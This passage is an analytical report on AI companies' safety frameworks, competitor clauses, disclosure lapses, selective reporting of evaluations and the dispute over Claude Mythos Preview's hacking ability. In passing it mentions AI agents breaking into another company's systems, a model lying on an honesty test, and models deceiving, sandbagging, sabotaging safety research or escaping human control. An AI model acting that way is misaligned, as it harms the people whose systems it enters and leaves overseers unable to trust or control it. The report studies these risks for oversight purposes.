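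Anthropic has also put some checks on its use of the marginal risk argument. If it concludes that the industry-wide risk is high but goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must publish what it knows about competitors' models and mitigations, how this affected its decision, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument is a major factor in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the risk report. Normally the chief executive and one other officer decide.

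The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite defended it in an online essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The employee wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But the employee accepted that readers could easily have taken the policy as a promise to pause even if other developers did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. In a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, a commenter quoted an earlier piece about commitments to delay AI "if needed" and found it odd to read into this an unstated exception for cases in which other groups did not delay.

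Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, blames AI companies for the race. He told Axios that they had stalled broad regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Even if he is right, a pause by one company now would not necessarily make the world safer.

### Three judgements about a rival

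To use such a clause properly, a company must judge that its rival's model has crossed a capability threshold, that the rival's mitigations are weaker, and that relaxing its own would add little risk. Williams and colleagues found that companies did not explain in their frameworks how they would make these judgements.

Companies find it hard to measure even their own models' capabilities, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. A competitor has much less information. It can test the public product and read the system card, but the developer may have used different tests or exaggerated the results. If the competitor overestimates the model's capabilities, it may relax its own protections in response to a danger that doesn't exist.

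Mitigations are even harder to see from outside. Developers keep some of them secret for commercial or security reasons, and two companies can protect equally well using different methods. OpenAI's new monitoring system, for example, includes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity, which a rival could not observe by using the product. A company that sees only part of a rival's protection will tend to underestimate it.

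The effect on total risk depends partly on how large an increase counts as "small" or "meaningful", and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave a figure. For deliberate misuse, a company can relax its safeguards without adding risk only if attackers know that the rival's model has weaker safeguards, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely.

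Errors also accumulate across the three judgements. If a company has an 80% chance of getting each one right, given that the earlier ones are right, it has only a 51% chance of getting all three right. Its errors will probably lean towards relaxing its rules, because that saves it money. When several developers can each decide to relax, it is more likely that at least one will do so by mistake, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

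Anthropic writes that it will often not know enough to tell whether one of its competitor-related commitments applies. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI said it had paused training in September 2026 without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards.

### How small increases add up

Even if developers accurately judge how much risk each model adds over the baseline, risk can increase greatly if the baseline keeps moving. Suppose five developers each have a model with a 0.10% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and each thinks an extra 0.02 percentage points over the latest competing model is too little to matter. Developer A relaxes its mitigations until its risk is 0.12%. Developer B takes A's model as its baseline and moves to 0.14%, and the others follow until E reaches 0.20%. In the second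 round, A compares its model with E's and moves to 0.22%.

| Developer | Risk at the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.22% |
| B | 0.10% | 0.14% | 0.24% |
| C | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.26% |
| D | 0.10% | 0.18% | 0.28% |
| E | 0.10% | 0.20% | 0.30% |
| Approximate total | 0.50% | 0.80% | 1.30% |

No developer exceeds its baseline by more than 0.02 percentage points, but the total rises by 60% in the first round and is 2.6 times its original level after the second. If all five had kept the starting level of 0.10% as their baseline, none could have gone above 0.12%, and the total could not have passed 0.60%. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of this kind of "risk creep".

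OpenAI's clause would not allow these steps, because the company must stay more protective than the rival it cites. The clause might still allow a sudden fall in standards. If one developer let its risk rise to 0.50% and the other four then moved to 0.49%, each of the four would still be safer than the first. The total risk would be about 2.5%, compared with 0.9% if the four had not moved. OpenAI would also have to conclude that its own move did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, so the protection depends on OpenAI's judgement.

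### What a lone strict company can achieve

The companies can reply that the risks of different models do not simply add up, because an attacker whom one model refuses can try another. Suppose a strict company's model receives a fifth of all attempts at misuse, and nine out of ten of the attackers it turns away switch to an equally useful rival. Its safeguards then stop only 2% of all attempts.

The safeguards may also be expensive. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. A rival without such monitoring could use that computing power for its products. If the strict company falls behind, it may lose access to the most advanced models for its safety research, and governments and other developers may listen to it less. It would then have given up its influence for a very small reduction in risk. A company may also be more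 honest in adopting a conditional rule than in making an unconditional promise it would abandon under pressure.

The strength of this argument depends on how many attackers switch. If only half do, the same company stops 10% of all attempts. Williams and colleagues note that strictness can also benefit a company commercially, because customers and skilled staff may prefer a company they trust, and it will be better prepared for later regulation. In Gan's simulation, one company's restraint also led its rivals to slow down somewhat.

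Another weakness of the argument about influence is that any developer that considers itself more careful than the rest can use it. If they all do, each has a reason to continue, and none slows down.

### Risks that grow with users or combine

The idea that a second unsafe model adds little danger applies best to a well-informed attacker who needs only one model, and poorly to accidents, where the harm depends on how many people use the models. Suppose two companies each have 100 million users, and a model without proper safeguards gives seriously harmful health advice to one user in a million. The first company's poor safeguards harm 100 people. If the second company relaxes its safeguards to match, it harms another 100.

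Loss of control is similar. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of escaping human control, and say that adding a second such model could double the probability of an escape. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of five such models escapes is 4.9%. That chance would be lower if the models tended to fail in the same circumstances, but it could be higher if one escaped system helped another, for example by sharing code.

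Two models can also be more dangerous together than either is alone. Suppose a weapons project has two difficult stages. The rival's model gets an attacker through the first stage 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time, while the company's own model has the reverse success rates. An attacker has a 9% chance of completing the project with either model alone and an 81% chance with both. If the company evaluated the models separately, they would look equally dangerous, and it could wrongly conclude that relaxing its safeguards would make no difference.

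Courts in some countries have rejected a similar defence. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would still hold every owner liable. Courts might apply the same reasoning to AI companies, particularly if the companies had recognised a risk and protected against it before weakening their safeguards. The brief does not include a full legal analysis.

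### Proposals for common standards

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they want standards that apply to their competitors too. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are good enough. In late 2026 Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI argued that common standards would keep careful developers from being at a disadvantage, but left open who would enforce them.

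A shared threshold also requires a shared measure. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom reported that OpenAI published its own models' scores to contribute to a common measure, but that outsiders cannot verify them because OpenAI calculated them on internal code.

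## What companies publish and what they hold back

Most of what developers report about danger is hard to verify from outside. Outsiders learn about a new model mainly from the developer's system card and published safety research. Several companies have promised in writing to report on their models, so outsiders can compare those promises with what the companies published and when.

### Late and missing reports

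Google and other developers pledged at the White House in July 2023 to publish a report on every major public model more powerful than the existing state of the art. The reports would cover tests for dangerous capabilities, as far as the companies could disclose them responsibly. Google made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct in October 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

In late March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet. Nolan and Kahn (2025) found in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that, as of 9 April, Google had still not published a safety report for the model. Google said that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", an answer it had first given a week earlier. It did not say whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, although it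 had given the British institute earlier Gemini models.

In a later technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google wrote that outside groups had tested an early version for "a number of weeks" and could turn off its safety filters. They did not test the final version. The one they tested was called "Preview 05-06", which suggests it dates from early May, more than a month after the March launch. If so, their findings came too late to affect that launch.

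Other companies had similar lapses. OpenAI published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after releasing it. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 with no system card, although Elon Musk, who heads the company, has long warned about the dangers of AI. According to Fortune (2025), xAI said it had tested the model internally but gave no details.

Google has since become more prompt. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) came out in the same month as the model, and Google said the card contained more essential information than earlier ones. A companion document, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), covers severe risks, such as the model helping with weapons and cyberattacks.

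### Disputes over what a promise covers

On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult problems. Google promises in its safety framework to carry out evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The new Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations.

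Google first replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later added that further safety tests had confirmed the model was safe to launch. According to Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, Google published a card for a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 19 February. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher gives the Midas Project's account and infers that Deep Think had been running on this unannounced model for a week. Outsiders had only Google's word that it ran the further tests. If it did, it may have kept its promise, because the wording Gallagher quotes is about doing evaluations, not publishing them.

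The Midas Project also complained that month about OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the company's first model with a "high" rating for cybersecurity. OpenAI said in *Cyber Safety*, a page for software developers, that this rating required additional safeguards. To protect against people misusing the model, the company trained it to refuse clearly malicious requests and sent suspicious traffic to a less capable model. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework also called for safeguards against a model that deceives people, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research, and that the company did not appear to have put them in place. Since January 2026, California law has required large developers to follow their own frameworks.

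Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card. According to OpenAI, the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work by itself for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It acknowledged that it had no definitive test of this ability and relied on indirect ones. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said he did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. California's attorney general would not say whether there was an investigation. Before the model went on sale, no independent body could have settled whether the safeguards were required.

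The same safeguards came up again in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted OpenAI had properly protected its large-scale internal use of models against misalignment. OpenAI's February defence would be harder to apply to agents that can attack another company's systems. Developers publish system cards when they release models, so outsiders learn little from these cards about a model that a company uses only internally.

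A numerical limit leaves less room for interpretation, but a company can still decide which models it covers. In August 2025, xAI said it would not deploy any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which exceeded the limit with a score of 71.9%. The company said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher objects that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with models that carry out tasks by themselves, as coding models do.

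### Scores for disclosure

Several groups have tried to compare developers systematically, most recently the Future of Life Institute in its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, ten of which concern information sharing. They used evidence up to 3 June from public documents, news reports and the companies' answers to a survey.

| Company | Overall grade | Information sharing |
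|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | B− |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | D− |

Most of the companies scored higher on information sharing than overall, so a company can earn a good disclosure grade and still have poor safety practices. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume they are truthful. It also has difficulty distinguishing companies that do little on safety from those that publish little about it. Each expert could decide how much weight to give each indicator.

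The information-sharing grade also covers more than disclosure. One indicator records whether a company answered the institute's own survey, which five of the nine did. Another records whether it endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The institute campaigns on AI risk, so companies may lose marks for disagreeing with its politics.

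*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies only on what they disclose. Its 100 indicators include training data, computing power, risk tests and the effects of a model after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14 and Anthropic's by 5. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

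Scores fell partly because the researchers substantially changed the indicators and added companies. They also depend on effort, since companies that prepared their own transparency reports scored considerably higher. But some companies did disclose less than before. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

A different scoring method can reverse a company's position. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used the Transparency Index as one of its starting points but gave nearly half the weight to safety evaluations and critical risks. It placed xAI among the best, at about 80%. A ranking is therefore weak evidence about a single company unless the reader knows what the researchers counted.

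A high score also doesn't mean that the published tests were good. Wan and colleagues found that companies often described their evaluations in too little detail for anyone to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much of the test material was also in the training data, where a model could have learned the answers. McCaslin and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests because existing reports often gave outsiders too little information to judge the tests.

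### Time for testing

The best-known evidence that testing periods have become shorter is a *Financial Times* report of April 2025. Testers had six months for OpenAI's GPT-4 but only days for o3, according to The Decoder's summary, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter. Their accounts are recollections rather than measurements, and the comparison covers only two models from one company.

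The figures on how long outside testers get with a model are firmer. The European Union's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside testers had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers have had longer in some other recent evaluations. These figures show that testing time is often short, but there are too few of them to show that it has shrunk across the industry.

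With three weeks or less, testers can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. They may miss a dangerous ability or report one that the model does not have. But during longer tests, the developer may keep changing the model and release a version that differs from the one the testers examined.

Competition gives developers a strong reason to keep tests short. A test lasting twenty business days takes four weeks, more than half of the seven weeks that a leading model typically stays first on Epoch AI's index.

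### How selective reporting flatters a model

A developer can also mislead readers with genuine results if it chooses which ones to publish. Suppose a model refuses 90% of dangerous requests. The developer tests it with 100 requests at a time, so chance typically moves the score by about three points in either direction. Its rule is to release the model only if the score is at least 95%. If it runs several tests, each with new requests, and reports only the best, the results are as follows:

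| Tests run | Average best score | Chance that the best score is at least 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 6% |
| 5 | 93.4% | 26% |
| 20 | 95.2% | 69% |

The model is the same in every row. A reader who sees a score of 95% would think the model answers five dangerous requests in a hundred, when it answers ten. A team can cause this error without intending to deceive anyone if it corrects a fault in the scoring or rephrases some questions after a bad result, and stops once the result looks right. A company or government that wanted a rival's model to look dangerous could create the opposite bias by reporting only the worst score.

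A reader can correct for the bias only if the developer reports how many tests it ran and all the results. This matters most when a score is near a threshold. A later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49% on MASK, just under the company's limit of 50%. Even a single test of 1,000 questions would have a margin of error of about three points, so 49% is weak evidence that the model meets the limit.

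Companies feel pressure to reach convenient conclusions about their own systems. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety framework, wrote that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher reports that Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led the company to make unreasonable judgements. That may be right, but readers of the published results cannot confirm it.

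Charnock and colleagues recommend giving outsiders lasting access to the same version of a model, so that outsiders can repeat the tests and developers cannot pick out the best runs. They also warn about developers that publish only the results of tests run with safeguards switched on. Such results can make a model seem less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed the safeguards.

### What company laboratories study

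Researchers' general knowledge of AI danger depends on published studies, and the most influential ones come from companies. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from six American universities and five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). The researchers classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. After they divided the credit for joint papers, the companies had fewer than half as many papers on generative AI as the universities but about 50% more citations.

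Only 4% of the companies' papers concerned areas where deployed systems can do serious harm, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and false answers. The companies' safety research concentrated on testing before release and on alignment, which means training models to behave as intended. Six company papers dealt with behavioural risks such as flattery and persuasion, but none of them covered addiction or emotional attachment to AI systems.

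Strauss and colleagues partly blame commercial incentives, because a company has little reason to publish findings that could put off customers or help people who are suing it. Their data only partly support this explanation, since the universities also neglected these areas (6% of their papers) and the companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety (16%, compared with 12% for the universities).

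Companies published almost as many papers as universities on accuracy, including false answers and coding errors (24 compared with 28), but far fewer on misinformation (8 compared with 53). This fits Askell and colleagues' expectation that companies will first study the faults their customers notice.

Strauss and colleagues argue that concern about extreme future dangers has drawn company research away from everyday harms. Their study does not show that companies neglect catastrophic risk. Their method is also rough. They searched titles and abstracts for keywords, used AI models to sort the papers, and left out system cards and papers available only on Meta's website. A count of publications also misses any research that a company keeps to itself.

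Some evidence suggests that companies are keeping more to themselves. The number of papers seems to have fallen between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. Strauss and colleagues cite the journalists Heikkilä and Morris, who reported that the lab might be publishing less for competitive reasons. But the lab was also changing from a pure research lab into the developer of Gemini, which could have reduced the number of papers by itself.

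Universities cannot easily fill the gaps, because companies hold the records of how people use their models and how the models fail. Strauss and colleagues suggest giving approved researchers limited samples of these records, giving auditors more of them, and giving regulators the power to demand the rest. They think companies would also need some legal protection, since the records could be used against them in court.

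### Security reasons and commercial reasons

Some findings should stay private. Full transcripts of a biological test might contain information about particular pathogens, and a detailed account of a safeguard's weaknesses would help people bypass it. Charnock and colleagues also describe commercial concerns. A competitor could copy a company's method of selecting training data, for example, and evaluators who work for several developers could carry knowledge from one to another.

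In the Seoul commitments, the companies reserved the right to withhold information about their safety evaluations if publishing it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". A company that does so does not have to say which reason applies, though it did promise to share the withheld details with its home government.

What a company withholds, and for how long, can give outsiders some idea of its reasons. An attacker gains nothing from knowing when a test took place, how many times the developer ran it or who the testers were, so the risk of misuse does not easily explain Google's silence about whether governments had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a company publishes information weeks after a release without having fixed a weakness in the meantime, security was probably not the reason for the delay.

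A company that fears misuse can still show its full results to people who will keep them confidential. Several developers already share many details of their evaluations with government institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). If a company refuses to do even this, its motive is more likely to be protecting its business or reputation than preventing misuse.

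Developers could make published documents easier to judge by marking each omission and giving the reason for it. An evaluator who had read the full document could then confirm that nothing important to the conclusion was missing. OpenAI has already given a weaker form of assurance. It told METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, but METR could not verify this.

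Some information, such as the details of how a company filters dangerous material out of its training data, could help both a competitor and someone trying to build a weapon. When a company withholds such information, outsiders cannot tell from the omission whether its motive is commercial or safety-related. The most useful question is then whether anyone independent has seen the material.

### Whether competition for trust rewards openness

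Defenders of competition can reply that developers have a commercial reason to be open, because customers prefer companies they trust. Wan and colleagues' scores offer some support. The three most transparent companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, averaged 78, and all sell mainly to other businesses. Google's fuller reporting on Gemini 3 Pro shows that a company can improve after criticism, but not that competition caused the improvement.

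The effect is much weaker among the largest developers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a very high one. Among the six companies that the researchers assessed every year, Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025, so neither seems to have thought its lead in openness was worth keeping.

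Business customers also have more reason to ask about some subjects than others. A bank that buys an AI system needs to know where the training data came from and how often the system makes mistakes, but it has little reason to ask whether the system could help someone make a dangerous pathogen.

Openness can also reduce the trust it is meant to earn. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex because OpenAI had published its framework, rated the model "high" and discussed the missing safeguards in the system card. xAI published no system card with Grok 4, so critics could complain about its absence but had no published results to examine. If customers and journalists react more strongly to a disclosed problem than to an undisclosed one, a company that competes for trust has a reason to test less or to publish only its best results.

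## The dispute over whether Anthropic overstated the danger of Claude Mythos Preview

A company can also gain from publishing an alarming result. A model that can break into secure software is very good with software, and many business customers pay for that skill. If companies exaggerate danger to attract these customers, competition can bias risk analysis upwards as well as downwards. Critics accused Anthropic of such exaggeration when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

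### What Anthropic claimed and stood to gain

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker can use. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long and warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

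Anthropic restricted the model to 11 named partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had comparable tools. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company added about 150 organisations in June and that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

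The programme was also good for business because it gave some of the world's largest technology companies access to the model, which they would pay for once the credits ran out. Anthropic also used the findings to argue that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI, an argument that supported its existing position on selling chips to China. Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that investors valued the company at $965 billion in May and that by August it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its revenue was then running at more than seven times the rate at the end of 2025. Demand for its coding tools explains part of this growth, and the figures do not show whether the warning contributed.

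Restricting access probably cost Anthropic some sales, unless it lacked the computing power to serve more customers. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the US government opposed wider access because computing power was short. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as replying that "compute is not a constraint."

### The sceptics' case

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI progress, gave three objections in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* the day after the announcement. He said that Anthropic had made one demonstration easier by switching off a protective layer that real software has, and that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of the same work in a simplified setting. He also thought the model was only incrementally better than its predecessors.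 "To a certain degree, I feel that we were played," he wrote, though he accepted that the demonstration showed a need for better regulation and technical preparation.

*Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, by the writer Cal Newport, makes a similar argument from Anthropic's own figures. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on one well-known security test, compared with 66.6% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Newport considered this solid progress but not a "nightmarish leap". However, the failure rate fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%. A gain in percentage points can look small when a model is already close to the maximum score.

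A chart by METR tracks the length of software tasks that AI models can complete. Mythos Preview had reached tasks that take people at least 16 hours, which alarmed many commentators. In May, Marcus pointed out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the chart is based on a 50% success rate and covers only software. He added that Mythos was "not actually far off trend" on Epoch AI's broader index of capability.

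That last claim came from an analysis by the technology writer Ramez Naam. According to *Claude Mythos #3*, a post on the blog thezvi, Naam found that the model was well above the trend for Anthropic's models but not above the trend for the industry. Anthropic had been behind OpenAI and had narrowly overtaken it. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether the analysis was meaningful. Even if Naam was right, a model can be on trend in general ability and far above trend in hacking, which was the subject of Anthropic's warning.

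### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025, six months before the Mythos announcement, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve a company or industry instead of the public. Sacks's theory was that Anthropic frightens governments into passing strict rules that only it can easily follow, which would drive out startups and open-weight models. He also blamed the company for state laws that he said were hurting startups.

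Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. In a longer reply, Amodei pointed to California's law on safety frameworks, which exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. The law applied to Anthropic, whose revenue was then running at about $7 billion a year. Amodei added that tens of thousands of startups were Anthropic's customers, so it had no reason to harm them.

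The exemption is a good answer to the charge about startups but a weaker one on open-weight models, because a large company that releases them, such as Meta, is well above the revenue limit. When Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, Amodei said he wanted rules that left room for open-weight models while dealing with their specific risks. Sacks replied that a federal regulator would create long queues of models awaiting approval and handicap the United States against China. Kahn disagreed with Sacks, noting that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules.

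Small (2026) reported that critics soon applied the charge to Mythos as well. An industry source quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Security expert* feared that Anthropic's voluntary restrictions would become the standard for the whole sector and put companies bound by them at a disadvantage internationally. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* also raises concerns about where the response to the model could lead, though it accepts that the model made a long-predicted risk real.

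Sacks said people should "take this seriously" when he discussed the Mythos warning, Fortune (2026) reported. His statement carries some weight because he had spent months arguing that Anthropic's warnings were a political tactic.

### The UK institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the most informative outside tests. It does not sell AI models, but it depends on developers for access to theirs. Its main test used a cyber range, a simulated computer network where a model can attempt an attack without harming anyone.

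The range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company's network. An attack on it has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. Many security tests measure one skill at a time, but this one required the model to plan and carry out a long series of dependent steps. AISI told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

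AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model was the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Much of this lead comes from the three complete runs, since the other seven must have averaged about 18 steps. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial system.

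AISI later received a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved further into its development. In May, AISI published its results for this checkpoint and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Model | Complete runs, "The Last Ones" | Complete runs, "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | none |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | none |
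| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | none |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at the first range, a gap as large as three successes versus six would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The newer version's success on "Cooling Tower" makes it more likely that the improvement was real.

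AISI also tested the models on separate, shorter hacking tasks. In February, it estimated that the length of tasks the best models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later clearly exceeded that trend. AISI required an 80% success rate, so Marcus's objection to METR's 50% standard does not apply to this result. But only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI said it was too early to tell whether progress had permanently sped up.

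The ranges were easier to attack than many real networks because they had no staff defending them, lacked common defensive tools and did not penalize a model for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could by itself attack at least small, poorly defended company networks once given access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. A range also cannot show how many people would try such attacks, how quickly defenders would respond or how much damage would follow.

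### Which claims held up

The outside evidence is strongest for Anthropic's claim about Mythos Preview's ability to exploit vulnerabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security tests, most of which measure this ability, into an index. It placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Some of the scores came from the developers, so the index is only partly independent, but AISI's results support the same conclusion.

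Epoch AI also explained why some people had seen no difference between the two models. Several early comparisons used a weaker version of Mythos Preview than the one Anthropic gave its partners, and others used tests on which both models were near the top score. The newer results partly address Marcus's complaint about the missing protective layer. Mythos Preview made a large gain on a test that leaves a browser's standard protections on, but that test does not require a model to escape the browser's isolation from the rest of the computer.

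Anthropic's claim about finding vulnerabilities is harder to assess. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. Mozilla fixed 271 problems in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. The partners found real flaws, but they were also searching much harder than before, with up to $100 million in free credits. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

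There is some evidence that other models would have found the same flaws. The security startup AISLE claimed that even small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, though recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of internet software, got one minor vulnerability and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. They had already used other AI tools, and the lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that the new model was notably better at finding problems. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage was probably less in finding flaws than in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

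Neither AISI nor Epoch AI tested Anthropic's broadest claim, that the spread of such models could severely harm economies and national security. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests and that GPT-5.5's release led to no catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe in the first few weeks is weak evidence of safety, because GPT-5.5 had safeguards and attackers may need time to adopt new tools. GPT-5.5's performance also supports Anthropic's prediction that other developers would soon have similar models.

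### Sincere and promotional warnings

A company's motives are hard to observe, and a warning can be both sincere and good advertising. Announcements are easy to make, so the useful evidence is conduct that would be riskier for a company that was exaggerating than for one that was not.

Suppose a reader initially thinks a company is equally likely to be honest or exaggerating. If an honest company would allow a government test 80% of the time and an exaggerating one 40% of the time, then learning that the company allowed the test raises the probability that it is honest from 50% to 67%. The test's result can raise this probability further, because AISI had the skill to discover if Mythos Preview was ordinary and no commercial reason to hide that finding.

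Anthropic also took a risk by making some of its claims checkable. It published details of several flaws after the software's maintainers had fixed them. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from an unpublished document. The hash does not reveal the document, but once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can confirm that it is the one the company had in April. If the flaws turned out to be trivial or imaginary, experts could show it.

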